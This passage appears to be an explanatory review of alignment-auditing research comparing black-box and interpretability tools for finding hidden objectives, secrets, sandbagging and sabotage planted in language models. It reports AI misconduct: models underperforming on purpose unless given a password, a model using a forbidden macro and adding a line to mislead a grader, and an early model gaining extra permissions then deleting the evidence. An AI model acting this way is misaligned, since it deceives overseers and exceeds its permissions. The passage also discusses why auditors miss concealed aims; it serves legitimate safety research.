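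The comparison also gave the black-box tools more help. Without a helper model, these tools were no better than conversation. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle each returned a fixed report on 50 generic prompts, so the auditor could not use them to examine a suspicious answer. The auditor also sometimes failed to use what a tool found. One target wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

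The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits of the two groups trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text is close to how those targets had learned the behaviour. Its overall success rate implies that it succeeded in only about 31 per cent of audits of targets trained on conversations. For conversation-trained targets with KTO, no black-box or white-box tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

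White-box tools helped the auditor identify some behaviours but not others. One target criticised AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Scaffolded prefilling and text completion, which don't require access to internals, each reached 15. Another target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the auditor identify this. In user sampling, the target wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

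### Secrets and hidden abilities

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that used a piece of knowledge but denied having it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an instruction hidden in an encoded string, and a third answered as though it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model.

When the auditor asked directly, prefilling and user sampling revealed the hidden instruction and the gender more than 90 per cent of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues give the plausible reason that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it at that moment. The internal tools helped more on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to answer.

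Almost no method worked on direct questions about the secret word, perhaps because training had strongly suppressed that word. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 21 per cent accuracy on a version of this task, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The opposing team had trained these two to imitate a weaker model and given harmless models odd habits to confuse the auditors.

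After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they raised false alarms on harmless models because of those models' habits, such as using double negatives.

In a second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because this training sometimes also improved harmless models. A developer could still use the training to remove sandbagging without first detecting it. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, but nobody has to read or understand the model's internals.

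Training can also make models more willing to report on themselves. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), GPT-4.1 almost never admitted to a hidden objective. After fine-tuning on self-reports, its F1 score on one question about such objectives rose from 0 to 0.98. But the fine-tuned model also scored 0.90 when judging transcripts from the original GPT-4.1. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model being readier to call a transcript suspicious, which another model could do equally well from outside.

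### Whether planted traits resemble real ones

The main objection to these games is that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that a naturally acquired aim would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted traits. They ran each model on text unrelated to its trait and compared its activations from before and after fine-tuning. An agent given these differences could identify what the fine-tuning was for, and clearly outperformed black-box baselines. Minder and colleagues conclude that such traits are artificially easy to detect, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

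In an earlier draft of Cywiński and colleagues' paper, white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, and the tools became largely ineffective on direct questions.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a result open to the same doubt. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, one of which was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In all six cases, the top-ranked feature matched the planted objective. But the researchers had collected activations from transcripts in which the model was already promoting the dessert, so anyone could have found the objective by reading the text.

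Planted traits may also be unusually hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models wrote no reasoning about sandbagging for auditors to read. These models may also lack a clear internal concept of what they are doing, which a model that sandbags as part of a plan would need. However, Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets acquired through long and varied training to be spread more widely through a network, and so to be harder to find than planted ones.

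The evidence so far suggests that auditing games overstate the usefulness of white-box tools more often than they understate it. *Would this change your answer?* found that tools that had helped in games did not help with behaviour that nobody had planted. However, it tested the tools on finding the causes of visible behaviour, not on finding concealed aims.

Researchers still need planted traits, because without a known answer they can count an audit's successes but not its misses. The best way to learn whether a tool works generally or only on one kind of training is to plant the same trait in several ways, as AuditBench does.

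### Internal findings in audits of released models

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its 2026 pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and during the training of Opus 4.8. Its researchers have described several of the findings.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Descriptions of its internal states repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of, for example, Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. That clue led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. This is the clearest case in which an internal finding led to the source of a problem. But the problem was a data error rather than an aim, and anyone could see the behaviour.

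In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception only when the model wrote the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator. An automated behavioural audit had already found the behaviour, and the internal evidence helped to interpret it.

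The findings about Mythos Preview are more worrying. During training, it used a macro (a kind of programming shortcut) that its instructions had forbidden, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing also report that an early version devised a way to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. In both episodes, the suspicious act was visible in the model's output, and the internals provided evidence about the motive.

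The Opus 4.8 case comes closest to a discovery that could not have been made from outputs. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the descriptions indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. Such reasoning is dangerous only if it changes what the model does, and a description alone is not enough to establish that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show one way to test this. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then took a description of its activations, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and used the autoencoder to turn the edit into a steering direction. Steering the model in that direction made odd answers much more common. The effect depended on details of the prompt and sampling, and they could not reproduce the original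 behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

No published audit of a released model appears to have used internals to uncover a harmful aim that the model's behaviour had not already suggested. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues describe a behavioural auditing agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, as well as several that Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state.

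Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit process on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and accused neither of the two harmless models. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their aims, so the test provides little evidence about whether the process would catch models that do.

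### What would show that internals are needed

FAR.AI's researchers argue that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its outputs may contain no evidence of the goal. To illustrate this, they trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny doing so. But the word itself is evidence, and an auditor could find it by comparing the model's physics answers with its other answers. A better demonstration would use a goal that has no visible effect until some condition is met, such as the appearance of a password that auditors could not guess.

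Researchers would need to instil this aim through long and varied training, so that it left no obvious trace. They would then give several groups of auditors the same budget. One group would have the best black-box tools, permission to fine-tune the model and a search engine for its training data. A second would have all of this plus internal tools. A control group would receive the internal tools' reports on a version of the model without the aim, as Cywiński and colleagues did. If these reports helped as much as reports on the target itself, the benefit could not have come from the target's internals.

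The auditors would have to choose layers and settings without earlier research on the target. They would also need to examine harmless models with strange habits, so that accusing every model would not count as success. Access to the target's internals would have proved necessary for finding this kind of aim if the group with that access were the only one to name the aim reliably, and the model then acted on it when researchers supplied the password.

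For a released model, the equivalent would be for the interpretability team to predict in writing what the model was aiming at and when it would act on that aim, before anyone had seen it do so. A separate team would look for the same aim with behavioural tests and fine-tuning. If that team found nothing and the prediction then came true, the internals would have revealed something the other methods missed. In most of the cases Anthropic has published, researchers saw the odd behaviour first and used the internals to explain it.
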